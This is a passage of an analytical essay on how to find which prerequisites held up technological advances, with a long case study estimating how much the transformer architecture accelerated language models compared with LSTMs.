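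**Advances that depend on each other.** Better chips make better AI possible, and demand for AI pays for better chips. Giving each generation its own node removes the loop from the graph, as the first section explained, but the advances still affect each other. In the invented history, a translation program needs only T and arrives one year after it. Suppose its sales could pay for enough compute within another year. If T arrives in year 5, the sales make no difference, because the compute arrives in year 6 anyway. If T arrives two years early, in year 3, the program arrives in year 4, its sales pay for the compute by year 5, and M arrives in year 8, one year sooner.

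This breaks the rule in the same way as the early substitute did. Translation (T) was off the critical path, but its early arrival opened a faster route to compute. If the graph includes an arrow from translation to compute as an alternative to the usual route, the rule still fails, but the gain can be predicted from the graph. Such arrows are easy to miss because no paper on language models would cite a translation product as the reason its authors could afford their chips.

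**Shared staff and money.** Two jobs with no technical connection can still delay each other if they need the same people. Kääb gives the example of two painters with five rooms to paint. No room depends on any other, but the painters can't paint three at once, so the third has to wait until one of the first two is finished. An "either/or" arrow can represent this wait.

Suppose the engineers who will build the compute H are busy with the feedback method F until year 4, and then need two years to build H. F has four years of float on the technical graph, but finishing it a year early would bring H forward to year 5 and M to year 8. F is therefore on the critical path, because H has to wait for the same engineers.

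Finishing one piece of work early can even delay a later advance. Suppose there are two research teams, and each always starts the first useful job available and never abandons one halfway. Team 1 works on A until year 4, and team 2 works on B until year 4. M needs two further pieces of work, each of which requires B and takes a team two years. The teams do one each and finish M in year 6. Now suppose team 1 finishes A, which M doesn't need, in year 3. B isn't ready, so team 1 begins an unrelated four-year project. Team 2 has to do both pieces of M in turn, and M arrives in year 8, two years later than before.

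*Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) proved that effects like this are limited when processors share a list of tasks under similar rules. Shortening tasks, removing prerequisites or adding processors can each make the whole list take longer. If the number of processors stays the same, the total time can never quite double, and with two processors it can grow by at most half. The paper also noted that after any such improvement, some order of tasks finishes at least as soon as before. In the example, the manager of team 1 could have kept the team waiting for a year until B was ready. Laboratories can also stop a project halfway and move people to something more urgent, so an early success doesn't have to cause a delay, though it can if nobody notices what the staff are needed for next.

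## How can one tell afterwards which prerequisite held an advance up?

The invented history came with its arrows and dates, so finding the critical path took only arithmetic. With real technology, somebody has to find the arrows, date the advances, and then decide whether the last prerequisite to arrive really caused the delay. Research papers are the obvious place to start, since researchers are expected to say what they built on.

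### Graphs read from papers

In *The Scientific Contribution Graph*, Jansen (2026) used a language model to collect these statements from 655,000 open-access papers in computer science, medicine, physics and other fields. The resulting graph contains 6 million contributions and 36 million prerequisite links between them. A contribution can be a method, a dataset, a finding or a new way of framing a problem, and the average paper has about nine.

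The model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each paper in full and listed its contributions. For each contribution, it listed the prerequisites the text described, about six on average, and the sources given for them. If a source was another paper, the model searched that paper's contributions and linked the prerequisite to the one that matched best. The collection began with about 120,000 papers on language processing and grew by adding the missing papers that the existing ones cited most. Each paper took about 43 calls to the model, and the whole graph cost roughly $80,000 in computing.

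Jansen checked small samples by hand. In 25 papers, the model found 91% of the contributions that a human expert listed, and a second expert with no part in the project got a similar result. For another 25 contributions, the model named 149 prerequisites, of which 10 were wrong, mostly because the connection was weak or reversed. Two newer models checked 250 random links against the papers, with GPT-5.5 rejecting 4% and Claude Sonnet 5 rejecting 12%. These results are good for an automatic method, but even a 4% error rate would mean more than a million wrong links among the 36 million.

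Jansen also tested whether models can predict prerequisites. Each of 2,000 problems described a contribution from 2021 to 2025 and listed 100 candidates, none from a later year. A few were the contribution's recorded prerequisites, and the rest were chosen because they looked similar. The model had to rank all 100. The score, mean average precision, is higher when the true prerequisites are nearer the top. If a problem has two and the model ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, which averages 0.75. The final score is the mean of these averages over all the problems.

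A random order scores 0.12. GPT-4o mini scored 0.14 on contributions published after its training data ended, while the best model in the test, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.48. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher, at 0.53, on older contributions, some of which it may have seen in training. The improvement is large, but the task is to guess what researchers will say they built on, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to identify which prerequisites were indispensable.

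Main path analysis is an older method, from 1989, for finding the most important route through a citation network. The analyst counts how many routes from the start of the network to its end pass through each arrow. If two routes lead into an arrow and two lead out, its count is four. The main path is the chain with the highest total count. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, note that this is the same calculation as finding a critical path, with counts in place of working times.

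Price and Evans tried the method on 22 real networks, including physics papers, American patents, Supreme Court decisions and the documents behind eight vaccines. Taking the chain with the most links worked about as well. But they think any single chain is misleading, because many others are almost as long, and they recommend looking at every document on one of the longest chains. In the network behind the Ebola vaccine Zabdeno, that leaves 201 documents out of 153,448.

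To find these documents, they count how many links shorter the longest chain through each document is than the longest chain overall. They call this number "criticality". It is a kind of float, counted in links instead of years, and is different from the probability of being on the critical path, which is also called criticality.

In most of the networks, the documents with no float included most or nearly all of the main path. In a network of computer science preprints, they included only 10% of it. Price and Evans suspect that this network has an unusual structure and needs a closer look. It has 11,114 links for 10,352 papers, or about one per paper, so most of what the papers built on is probably missing. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to identify the critical path of AI from citations alone.

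### What the papers leave out

The first section separated three meanings of an arrow, and "built on" is weaker than "could not have come without". Suppose a group writes that its new model modifies a training formula published by Smith. A graph like Jansen's will correctly link Smith's formula to the new model. But if Smith had never published, the group might have modified somebody else's formula, or worked out a similar one in a week, and it would have no reason to mention this in the paper. Jansen's model labels direct prerequisites "core" and indirect ones "peripheral", but a direct prerequisite can still be easy to replace.

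Counting links also ignores time. Ten small papers that follow one another within a year make a longer chain than two breakthroughs ten years apart. Adding publication dates would only partly fix this, because researchers in a busy field nearly always cite something from the last few months. If every citation counted as a requirement, the newest paper on each reference list would seem to have held up the work, even though it is often just the latest one the researchers read.

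Citations also miss some prerequisites. Of the prerequisites in Jansen's graph, 61% come from other papers, 34% from earlier parts of the same paper, and only 5% are things like software and tools. Chip prices hardly appear, and neither do managers' decisions to spend ten times as much on an experiment as anyone had before. Price and Evans acknowledge that citations can't capture all the social and institutional influences on technology. Substitutes that nobody tried left no papers, and people seldom publish their failures.

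A prerequisite graph drawn from the literature is therefore a good source of candidates, including datasets or methods that a historian may have forgotten. Choosing among them takes other evidence, and the most useful is usually how long people waited for each one.

### How long inventions usually wait

In 2026 the writer Brian Potter used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. The study found that most could not have. *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a Marginal Revolution post about the study, concludes that people tend to invent useful technologies quite quickly once they are possible.

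The post gives the example of the aeroplane, which needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared in about 1880, so the earliest feasible date for an aeroplane was the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. People had been sketching flying machines for centuries, so one more sketch in 1850 would have made no difference, but a light engine might have made a big one.

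The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete were exceptions that came very long after they could have, and canning and the Jacquard loom were also quite late. In these cases the parts were available, but somebody still had to think of combining them or believe that it was worth doing.

These answers rest on one model's judgement. The model learned much of what it knows about inventions from writers who already explain them by what came before, so it may find prerequisites a little too easily. Potter published the prompt and the answer for each invention, so specialists can check the cases they know. The pattern is also too coarse to support many conclusions about AI. By its standard the Wright brothers were only just behind the earliest feasible date, although they flew about 15 years after it, and a gap that long would cover most of the history of modern language models.

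### What it takes to show that something could have come sooner

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, argues for stricter standards in these debates in *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, published on The Roots of Progress. He begins with Hero's engine, an ancient device in which a small metal ball spins as steam escapes from it. The device could never have done useful work, though some people conclude from it that the Romans could have had steam power. By one analysis, James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque. Crawford considers an impractical invention only a demonstration.

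Anyone who claims that an invention could have come much earlier has to show that none of its parts, materials or manufacturing processes was the obstacle. For example, Crawford once described the earliest ancestor of the bicycle as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies. A reader pointed out that it reportedly also had brass ball bearings, which were much newer and may have been essential for reducing friction.

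The opposite claim, that something could not have come before a particular technology, needs different evidence. Crawford looks for a strong motive, several earlier attempts (including some that worked), a measurable shortcoming in those attempts, and a new technology that removed that shortcoming. The electronic computer meets all four conditions. Engineers had already built computers with mechanical relays, and the military wanted faster ones. ENIAC, completed in 1945, used over 17,000 vacuum tubes and was about 600 times faster at division than the relay-based Harvard Mark I. Crawford is therefore confident that the computer could not have existed before the vacuum tube amplifier, which dates from 1907.

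This is a strong argument that the tube was necessary, but a weak one that it determined when ENIAC was built. ENIAC came 38 years after the tube, and if the tube had arrived in 1905 instead of 1907, ENIAC would very likely not have been ready in 1943. Crawford considers two explanations for the gap. Engineers may have needed more reliable tubes, or they may have lacked only "a key insight" after 1907. The evidence for the first explanation is weaker because Crawford knows of no failed attempt to build an electronic computer with the older tubes.

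### Reading a short or a long wait

A wait is easier to interpret after subtracting the time that the work would normally take:

unexplained wait = date of the advance − date of its last known prerequisite − normal working time

If an advance follows its last known prerequisite by little more than the time the work normally takes, that prerequisite was probably binding. If the gap is much longer, something else arrived later, often the idea itself. Suppose the last known prerequisite arrives in year 10 and the work normally takes two years. An advance in year 12 or 13 suggests that people had been waiting for the prerequisite. An advance in year 20 leaves eight years unexplained, so the prerequisite could have come up to eight years later without delaying the advance, provided that the idea would still have occurred to somebody at the same time. The unexplained wait is therefore a rough estimate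 of the prerequisite's float.

Ideas can have float too. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device similar to the transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs went to patent the transistor itself. According to Potter's earlier study, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), the materials of the 1920s would almost certainly have made a working version impossible. Lilienfeld's early idea therefore did not make the transistor arrive any sooner.

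The main difficulty is deciding how long a wait is normal. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, Crawford measures the wait from when an invention is technically possible and somebody would pay for it. Someone still has to have the idea, get free of other projects, find money and work through the failures. Crawford isn't surprised by waits of many years for recent inventions, several decades for those of the 18th and 19th centuries, or centuries for earlier ones. More researchers, faster communication and a bigger market should all shorten the wait. AI has had all three in recent years, so even a three- or four-year gap there needs explaining, although it would be normal in the history of steam.

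A wait can also seem long because the historian has missed a prerequisite. Crawford used to wonder why navies took until the late 1700s to adopt flag signals, which are simple and obviously useful in battle. Then the historian Anton Howes pointed out that sailors needed telescopes on board to make out distant flags. The wait is much shorter when counted from the time ships had telescopes, and little of it is left to explain.

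The time between a prerequisite and the advance may also be filled with work that depends on the prerequisite. More than a decade passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and the Florey laboratory's success in turning it into a drug. If people spent those years on problems they could study only with the mould in hand, an earlier discovery would have meant an earlier drug. If the discovery mostly sat unused until the laboratory took an interest, discovering it earlier might not have brought the drug sooner. The dates of the discovery and the drug can't distinguish these cases, so the historian also needs to know when the work began.

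A short wait between a prerequisite and an advance can also mislead. Dozens of new methods, chips and datasets appear in AI every year, so a historian who looks back from almost any milestone will find a plausible prerequisite that arrived just before it. It is safer to list the requirements first and date them afterwards. It also helps to ask what people could do after the last requirement arrived that they couldn't do before.

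Even then, a historian can explain away almost anything. Crawford couldn't immediately think of a gap that the model failed to explain. A reader replied that a model that allows any delay to be attributed to social context is hard to prove wrong. That objection seems fair as long as the normal wait remains vague, but it is much weaker if the historian names a normal wait before checking the dates.

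### Was anyone else close?

When an idea would have arrived without its originator depends on who else might have had it. In the 2025 study, Potter looked for people who had independently worked on the same invention, for about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found them for 105. For 72 inventions, or 38% of the total, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each developed a jet engine in the 1930s, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

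When several people arrive at the same invention within a year or two of each other, they were probably all waiting for the same prerequisite. If any one of them had given up, the invention would have come only slightly later.

Most ideas are much less likely to be discovered independently by someone else. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies of ordinary research, in which a scientist has roughly a 2–3% chance of being beaten to a result during a project. If a project lasts a year and that chance stays the same every year, the probability that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years is between 54% (0.97²⁰) and 67% (0.98²⁰). The mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier around 1990, it turned out that they had done a lot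 of work on such problems.

The two results are compatible because Potter's list contains only inventions that became famous, and many of them solved problems that people already knew were important. Clancy also concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people expect to be big, and uncommon for other ideas. For AI, this suggests that if one laboratory had not fixed a problem that was frustrating every large laboratory, another would have fixed it soon after. A method from a small group working on something unfashionable could have taken much longer to appear without that group, even if it later proved just as important.

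### Four tests for AI ideas

The best evidence that a prerequisite held up an advance is that people tried to make the advance without it and failed for a reason that it later removed. According to Potter, there were more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831, so the idea was not missing. In AI, the equivalent would be a group that trained the right kind of model on the right kind of data and got poor results until it had more compute. If nobody had tried, the advance may have been possible for years before anyone made it. But people rarely publish their failures, so the evidence often has to come from interviews, old code or a remark in a later paper.

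If people were waiting for a prerequisite, they should start using it almost immediately. A method that sat unused for five years had float, at least for the milestone in question. The date work on the milestone began is better evidence than the date the results came out, because companies can keep a successful method secret for months. But rapid uptake doesn't prove that a method was essential, because researchers will switch within weeks to something that saves them 10% if it only means changing a few lines of code.

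One test is to ask what people would have used instead of the prerequisite. The economist Robert Fogel did this in 1964 for American railroads. Historians then generally believed that the country's growth in the 19th century had depended on them. In much of the country, the substitutes would have been rivers and canals. Fogel simulated the canals that people would have dug, according to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?*

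The measure was the "social saving", the extra cost of moving the same goods without railroads. For long-distance trade, Fogel studied wheat, corn, beef and pork on a sample of 30 routes between western and eastern cities. He included lost cargo, slower journeys and the months when canals froze in the cost of water transport. Lance Davis, an economic historian who reviewed the book, gives the result as 0.6% of national output. Shorter hauls within each region added 2.1% by one measure and 2.8% by another. The addition falls to about 1% if people would have built more canals and better roads in the absence of railroads.

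Fogel also expressed the loss as a delay, which is the measure required for a prerequisite graph. Without railroads, Americans would have reached their 1 January 1890 income per person by 31 March of that year. Davis adds that Fogel chose assumptions that worked against this conclusion. For example, Fogel assumed that farms and markets would stay where they were, although without railroads people would surely have moved some of them closer to water.

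Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, estimate a much larger loss by adding a second loss to Fogel's 2.7% of output for transport costs. Manufacturers in the 19th century were using less labour and material than would have been worthwhile, partly because they had trouble borrowing. Railroads gave them access to more customers, so they expanded, and the extra output was worth more than it cost. Without railroads, losing this gain would have lowered national productivity by a further 5.5%, even with the same population. If fewer people had also come to the United States, the loss would have been 27%. Extra canals would have made up only a small part of it.

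The difference matters when the loss is converted into a delay. If income per person grows by 2% a year, making up a loss of 0.6% takes under four months. Making up 2.7% takes nearly a year and a half, and 8.2% (the sum of 2.7% and 5.5%) takes more than four years. Most of the increase comes from activities people would have given up, rather than from the extra cost of doing the same things another way.

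The same problem arises with AI. We can fairly easily find an older architecture or training method that could have done the same job at a higher price, but it is much harder to estimate how many companies would have used it at that price, or how much they would have spent on chips. On the other hand, a rejected method usually looks worse than it would have with the same amount of research, because thousands of researchers worked for years on improving the winning method.

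AI researchers can partly test what would have happened without an idea, which historians of railroads cannot do. In an experiment called an ablation, they train one model with the idea and a similar one without it, then compare the results. If the model without the idea catches up when given more compute, the ratio between the two amounts of compute is the idea's compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 8 means the older method needs eight times as much compute for the same performance.

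This too converts into a delay, if the affordable amount of compute grows by a steady factor each year:

delay without the idea = log(compute-equivalent gain) / log(yearly growth factor)

If affordable compute doubles every year, losing an idea with a gain of 8 delays progress by three years. If a substitute with a gain of 4 was already available, the remaining factor is 2 and the delay is one year. If the older method can't catch up however much compute it uses, the idea was a strict requirement, at least until somebody found a substitute.

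The formula assumes that compute would have grown just as fast without the idea, but investors might have bought fewer chips if the models had been worse. Hornbeck and Rotemberg reject the same kind of assumption for railroads. The experiment can also exaggerate an idea's value when researchers remove it from a system whose other settings they chose to suit it. A fairer comparison tunes the settings for the older method too. A gain measured on small models may also be larger or smaller at the size needed for the milestone.

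An ablation also estimates only how much later the milestone would have come without the idea, not whether having the idea earlier would have brought the milestone forward. The speed of adoption helps answer the second question. If a method gave a large gain but spread slowly, something else was probably still missing. Methods with tiny gains that spread very quickly were probably just easy to adopt.

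## Did modern language models have to wait for attention and the transformer?

Nearly every leading language model is a transformer, so the transformer is an obvious candidate for a binding prerequisite. It is also one of the few AI ideas that researchers have compared with its predecessor over a range of model sizes, so we can estimate how many years progress would have been delayed without it.

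### From recurrent networks to the transformer

Before 2017, most neural language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each word, it calculates a new hidden state from that word and the previous hidden state. Information from early in the text tends to fade as later words overwrite it. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, reduces this problem with gates, which are learned controls over how much of the old summary to keep and how much new information to add.

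In 2013 and 2014 several groups built translation systems out of two such networks. The first, the encoder, squeezed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers, and the second, the decoder, produced the translation from that list. The list was the same length for a sentence of 50 words as for a sentence of five, and quality dropped quickly as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list for every source word instead. Before producing each word of the translation, their decoder scores every source word for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average:

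context for translated word *i* = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Attention is this weighted average, in which hⱼ is the list for source word *j* and αᵢⱼ is that list's weight when the decoder produces word *i*.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained translation systems with and without attention on the same English and French texts. They measured the results with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. The system without attention scored 17.8 and the one with it scored 26.8. Even a version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words outscored the system without attention trained on sentences of up to 50. The system without attention began translating one long sentence about hospital admissions correctly but strayed from the meaning partway through, turning a doctor's "status as a health care worker" into his state of health.

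The system with attention was still a recurrent network, so it had to process each text in order. The hidden state for word 100 depends on the one for word 99, so a computer can't calculate both at once. This was a poor fit for graphics chips, which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at the same time.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. In their transformer, every word in a text attends directly to the other words in the same text, which is called self-attention. The network calculates three lists for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words to get the weights, then uses these weights to average the values:

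attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole text, *d* is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. A chip can do all this in a few large multiplications. The number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text in a recurrent layer but stays the same in a self-attention layer. However, self-attention compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

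The gain in parallel work applies mainly to training. The training text already exists, so the network can predict all the words in it at once, as long as it predicts each word only from the words before it. A transformer still writes new text one word at a time.

The larger of Vaswani and colleagues' two models trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. It scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, two points above the best earlier result, which had combined several models.

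### What was the transformer waiting for?

These advances form a small graph, though its arrows don't all mean the same thing:

| Arrow | What it means |
|---|---|
| Neural translation (2013–14) → attention (2014) | Attention fixed a fault in these systems |
| Attention (2014) → transformer (2017) | A strict requirement, since a transformer consists largely of attention |
| Residual connections (2015) → transformer | Close to a strict requirement for training many layers |
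| Layer normalisation (2016) → transformer | Probably an aid that makes training more reliable |
| Transformer → large language models | Disputed |

Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so that signals can pass through many layers without fading. Layer normalisation keeps the network's internal values within a sensible range. The original transformer uses both around every attention block.

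Attention followed neural translation within about a year, which suggests that it depended on neural translation coming first. People noticed that neural systems translated long sentences poorly almost as soon as they had systems that could translate sentences, and attention, the fix, came the same year.

But neural translation may not have been the only way to reach attention. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, a tutorial proposal on the writer Gwern's website, sketches an imaginary history without the LSTM. It starts with counts of short word sequences, moves on to networks that slide a small filter along the text, then widens the filter to cover the whole text, and finally makes the filter's weights depend on the words. The proposal acknowledges that the last step, to self-attention, is the hardest to motivate, and that the real transformer came from a huge amount of trial and error.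 The route is also easier to see in hindsight, since one of its steps, MLP-Mixer, appeared in 2021, four years after the transformer. So although the sketch is decent evidence that the LSTM was not strictly necessary, it is poor evidence that anyone would have reached the transformer sooner without it.

If residual connections were indispensable, attention had more than a year of float, so publishing it in 2013 would not have made a deep transformer trainable before 2015. The float is less certain if researchers also needed experience with attention before they would trust it on its own. Between 2014 and 2017 they used self-attention for reading comprehension and summarization, and a few models used attention without recurrence. If attention had been published earlier, this work could have started earlier.

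Other people were working on the same bottleneck, and some had built models that could be trained in parallel before the transformer existed. Vaswani and colleagues mention three earlier designs that also avoided working through a text in order, including ByteNet and ConvS2S. Both use convolutions, which are filters that combine each word with its neighbours, and can process a whole sequence in parallel. On English-to-German translation, ConvS2S scored 25.2, slightly above the 24.6 of Google's recurrent system, with less than half the training compute.

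The convolutional designs were worse at connecting distant words. In ConvS2S, the number of operations needed to connect two words grows in proportion to the distance between them, and in ByteNet it grows with the logarithm of the distance. In a transformer, any two words are one step apart, which makes it easier to learn relationships between distant words, such as which noun a pronoun refers to.

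### How much compute did the transformer save?

Ho and colleagues had already estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to train language models by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, but they didn't show which methods were responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training (large models have billions). They replaced one modern component at a time with an older or different one and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. No single modern component reduced the compute needed by a factor of two. Moving the normalisation step to its modern position reduced it by a factor of 1.87, and adjusting the parameters with the optimiser AdamW instead of a simpler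 rule reduced it by 1.67. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word order and 1.17 for a newer function inside each layer. The schedule for slowing down the adjustments made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. Four of the changes should together have cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but a transformer without any of them needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might well perform worse than it did in a Model T.

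Next they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same web text and compared how quickly each one's loss fell. Loss is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. Earlier estimates of the same gain were 60 times and, for slightly larger training runs, 20 to 50 times.

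The gain rises because the two curves have different slopes. Some loss is unavoidable because text can't be predicted perfectly. The rest falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4 (10^0.39).

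At 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues' curves and estimates imply a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, a recommendation to train somewhat smaller models on more text, adds a factor of 3.7. The remaining 2.6 covers the small refinements and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, or 88% together with Chinchilla. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, gave 91% in its summary of the first version, which extended the curves to 2025.

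The Chinchilla figure comes from a calculation, not an experiment. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older advice until the correction and then switched, but nobody knows what training recipe many of them used.

The transformer figure comes from experiments on very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight chips. The 2023 figure extends the curves to roughly 100,000 times more compute than the experiments used, so a small error in a slope changes the figure a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25% in each direction, while keeping the loss they had measured for small models, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860.

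Better settings might also have narrowed the LSTM's gap with the transformer. The LSTM had a single layer, and its training traced the causes of each error back through only 32 words. Gundlach and colleagues got worse results with two layers at every size they tested, but the best number of layers could be different in a much larger model. They also found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers.

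Other choices probably favoured the LSTM. The training passages were only 128 words or word fragments long, and a recurrent network's fading memory is a bigger handicap on longer ones. Counting calculations also leaves out how many a chip can do at once. An LSTM that needed 77 times as many calculations could have taken much more than 77 times as long to train.

### From compute to years

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. The formula from the last section, log(gain) / log(yearly growth), turns their gains into delays. The study does not make this conversion, so the last column below is separate arithmetic on its figures:

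| Change | Where it applies | Gain | Delay without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | Fairly poor loss | 7.9 | 1.5 years |
| LSTM to transformer | Better loss | 29 | 2.4 years |
| LSTM to transformer | 2017 compute (extrapolated) | 77 | 3.1 years |
| LSTM to early transformer | 2023 compute (extrapolated) | 352 | 4.2 years |
| Chinchilla correction | 2023 compute (calculated) | 3.7 | 0.9 years |

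If the error in the slopes affects only the transformer's share of the total, the total's range of 485 to 35,860 implies a transformer gain of about 50 to 3,800. The 4.2-year estimate could then range from 2.8 to 5.8 years.

The delay from losing the transformer grows from 3.1 years for a 2017 model to 5.1 years for a 2023 model. The early transformers behind the figure of 352 were sized by the older advice, which hardly mattered at 2017 scale but substantially reduced efficiency by 2023. With the sizing corrected, the transformer's gain at 2023 compute is about 1,300, or 5.1 years. LSTMs alone would have needed about eight years to make the progress that transformers made in those six years.

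This is also why measured progress in AI methods depends so much on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no yearly improvement.

Having the transformer earlier might have sped up progress much less than not having it would have slowed progress. A transformer published in 2015 would have improved the models of 2015 and 2016. A model that also needed 2023's compute would not have arrived any sooner, unless the transformer's early success had persuaded someone to buy the chips earlier. But the transformer might not have caused much excitement in 2015, because its advantage was smaller on the smaller models of the time. Gundlach and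 colleagues warn that ideas of this kind are hard to recognise until someone has tested them with a lot of compute.

### Would recurrent networks have stopped improving?

The arithmetic assumes that LSTMs would have kept improving at their slower rate and that nobody would have replaced them. Two AI safety researchers, Yudkowsky and Christiano, disagreed about such questions in a 2021 written conversation, *More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. They were debating more broadly whether AI advances through a few big insights or many small ones.

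Yudkowsky suspected that the best methods from before the transformer would "just flatly not work or asymptote" if scaled up even to the size of GPT-1. Christiano replied that this is true of almost any method developed at one scale and then used at a much larger one, and that such a method would do much worse than one people had kept adjusting along the way. He also thought the transformer was a smaller jump than earlier improvements such as residual connections, and summed up its history as "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention".

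Christiano was surprised that the transformer seemed to have cut the compute needed for translation by a factor of up to 100 in a single paper, but the paper's figures are less clear-cut. Vaswani and colleagues' smaller model beat the best earlier result for translation into German with about a twenty-third of the compute, but for French it scored below every older system they listed. A reader who recalculated the saving got anything from none to more than 300-fold, depending on the comparison.

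One commenter on the conversation argued that recurrent networks would have reached a dead end. Without transformers, the commenter thought, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen it fail, and stopped. Other companies wouldn't have gone on to build large models, and the field would have kept using small recurrent networks. The commenter cited a graph in OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling, in which LSTMs appeared to falter beyond 100 million parameters. The commenter also thought we could observe the counterfactual "by simply looking", since nobody had made a large recurrent network succeed.

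The reply was that nobody can observe what other researchers would have done. LSTMs with attention were already popular when the transformer appeared, so the commenter needed to explain whether the imagined history was one where attention never caught on, or one where everyone used it for translation without thinking of self-attention.

I find the reply more convincing as history, though the commenter may well be right about plain LSTMs.

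The absence of large recurrent networks after 2017 is weak evidence that modern language models had to wait for the transformer, because people who wanted to build a large model by then had a better design.

The delays in the table also depend on what was missing. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM has no attention, so their figures measure the loss of both attention and the transformer. If only the transformer had been missing, researchers would still have had LSTMs with attention, which could do rather well, though not as well as transformers. In 2019 Stephen Merity tested one such LSTM, called SHA-RNN, on compressing text from Wikipedia, where a better language model needs fewer bits. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Language Modeling on One GPU*, it needed 1.068 bits per character, against 0.99 for a transformer with twice as many parameters. Another transformer beat SHA-RNN with fewer parameters.

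Another group might also have invented the transformer a little later. Suppose a model arrived in 2020, three years after the transformer. With only plain LSTMs, by the figures above, it would have arrived about four years later, in 2024. If another group had published a similar design in 2019 and the remaining work had still taken three years, the model would have arrived in 2022. But if the date depended on when enough compute became available, and the remaining work needed only one year, the model would still have arrived in 2020.

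If "Attention Is All You Need" had not been published, a delay of two years or less seems more likely than one of four. Self-attention was already in use, several groups were trying to get rid of recurrence, and translation was valuable enough for large companies to keep working on it. Independent discovery is relatively common in such conditions. But nobody has found a second group that was about to publish a transformer, so this estimate is a judgement based on how research usually goes.

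### Designs that came later

Researchers have since built several alternatives that avoid the transformer's rapid growth in computation as texts get longer. State-space models, such as Mamba, keep a running summary of fixed size, as recurrent networks do, but update it by a rule simple enough for a chip to process a whole training text in parallel. Hybrids combine layers of this kind with ordinary attention. Work on them continues, and the reading list *‘RNN’ directory* includes Kimi Linear, MesaNet and a reasoning model based on Mamba, all from 2025.

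The most direct comparison is between transformers and xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can also train in parallel. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. For the same compute, xLSTM had the lower loss across a range of almost five orders of magnitude. It uses less compute than attention to combine information from different words, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model.

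The largest of these runs used more compute than the 2023 level in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, so the growing disadvantage they found seems to come from the old LSTM rather than from recurrence in general.

The size of xLSTM's lead is uncertain for several reasons. Sepp Hochreiter, one of its developers, also co-invented the original LSTM, and the training settings for both designs came from an earlier xLSTM model. The comparison used a standard transformer in the style of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, without mixture of experts. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a model that relies on a fixed-size summary could have lower loss and still be worse than attention at retrieving one exact detail from a long document.

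xLSTM appeared in 2024, but it might have appeared at a very different time without the transformer. Like a transformer, it has simple layers that process each word separately, which alternate with its memory layers. Its developers also already knew that parallel training on a huge scale would work well, which they would otherwise have had to learn some other way. On the other hand, the transformer's success drew away people and money that might have produced a better recurrent network much sooner.

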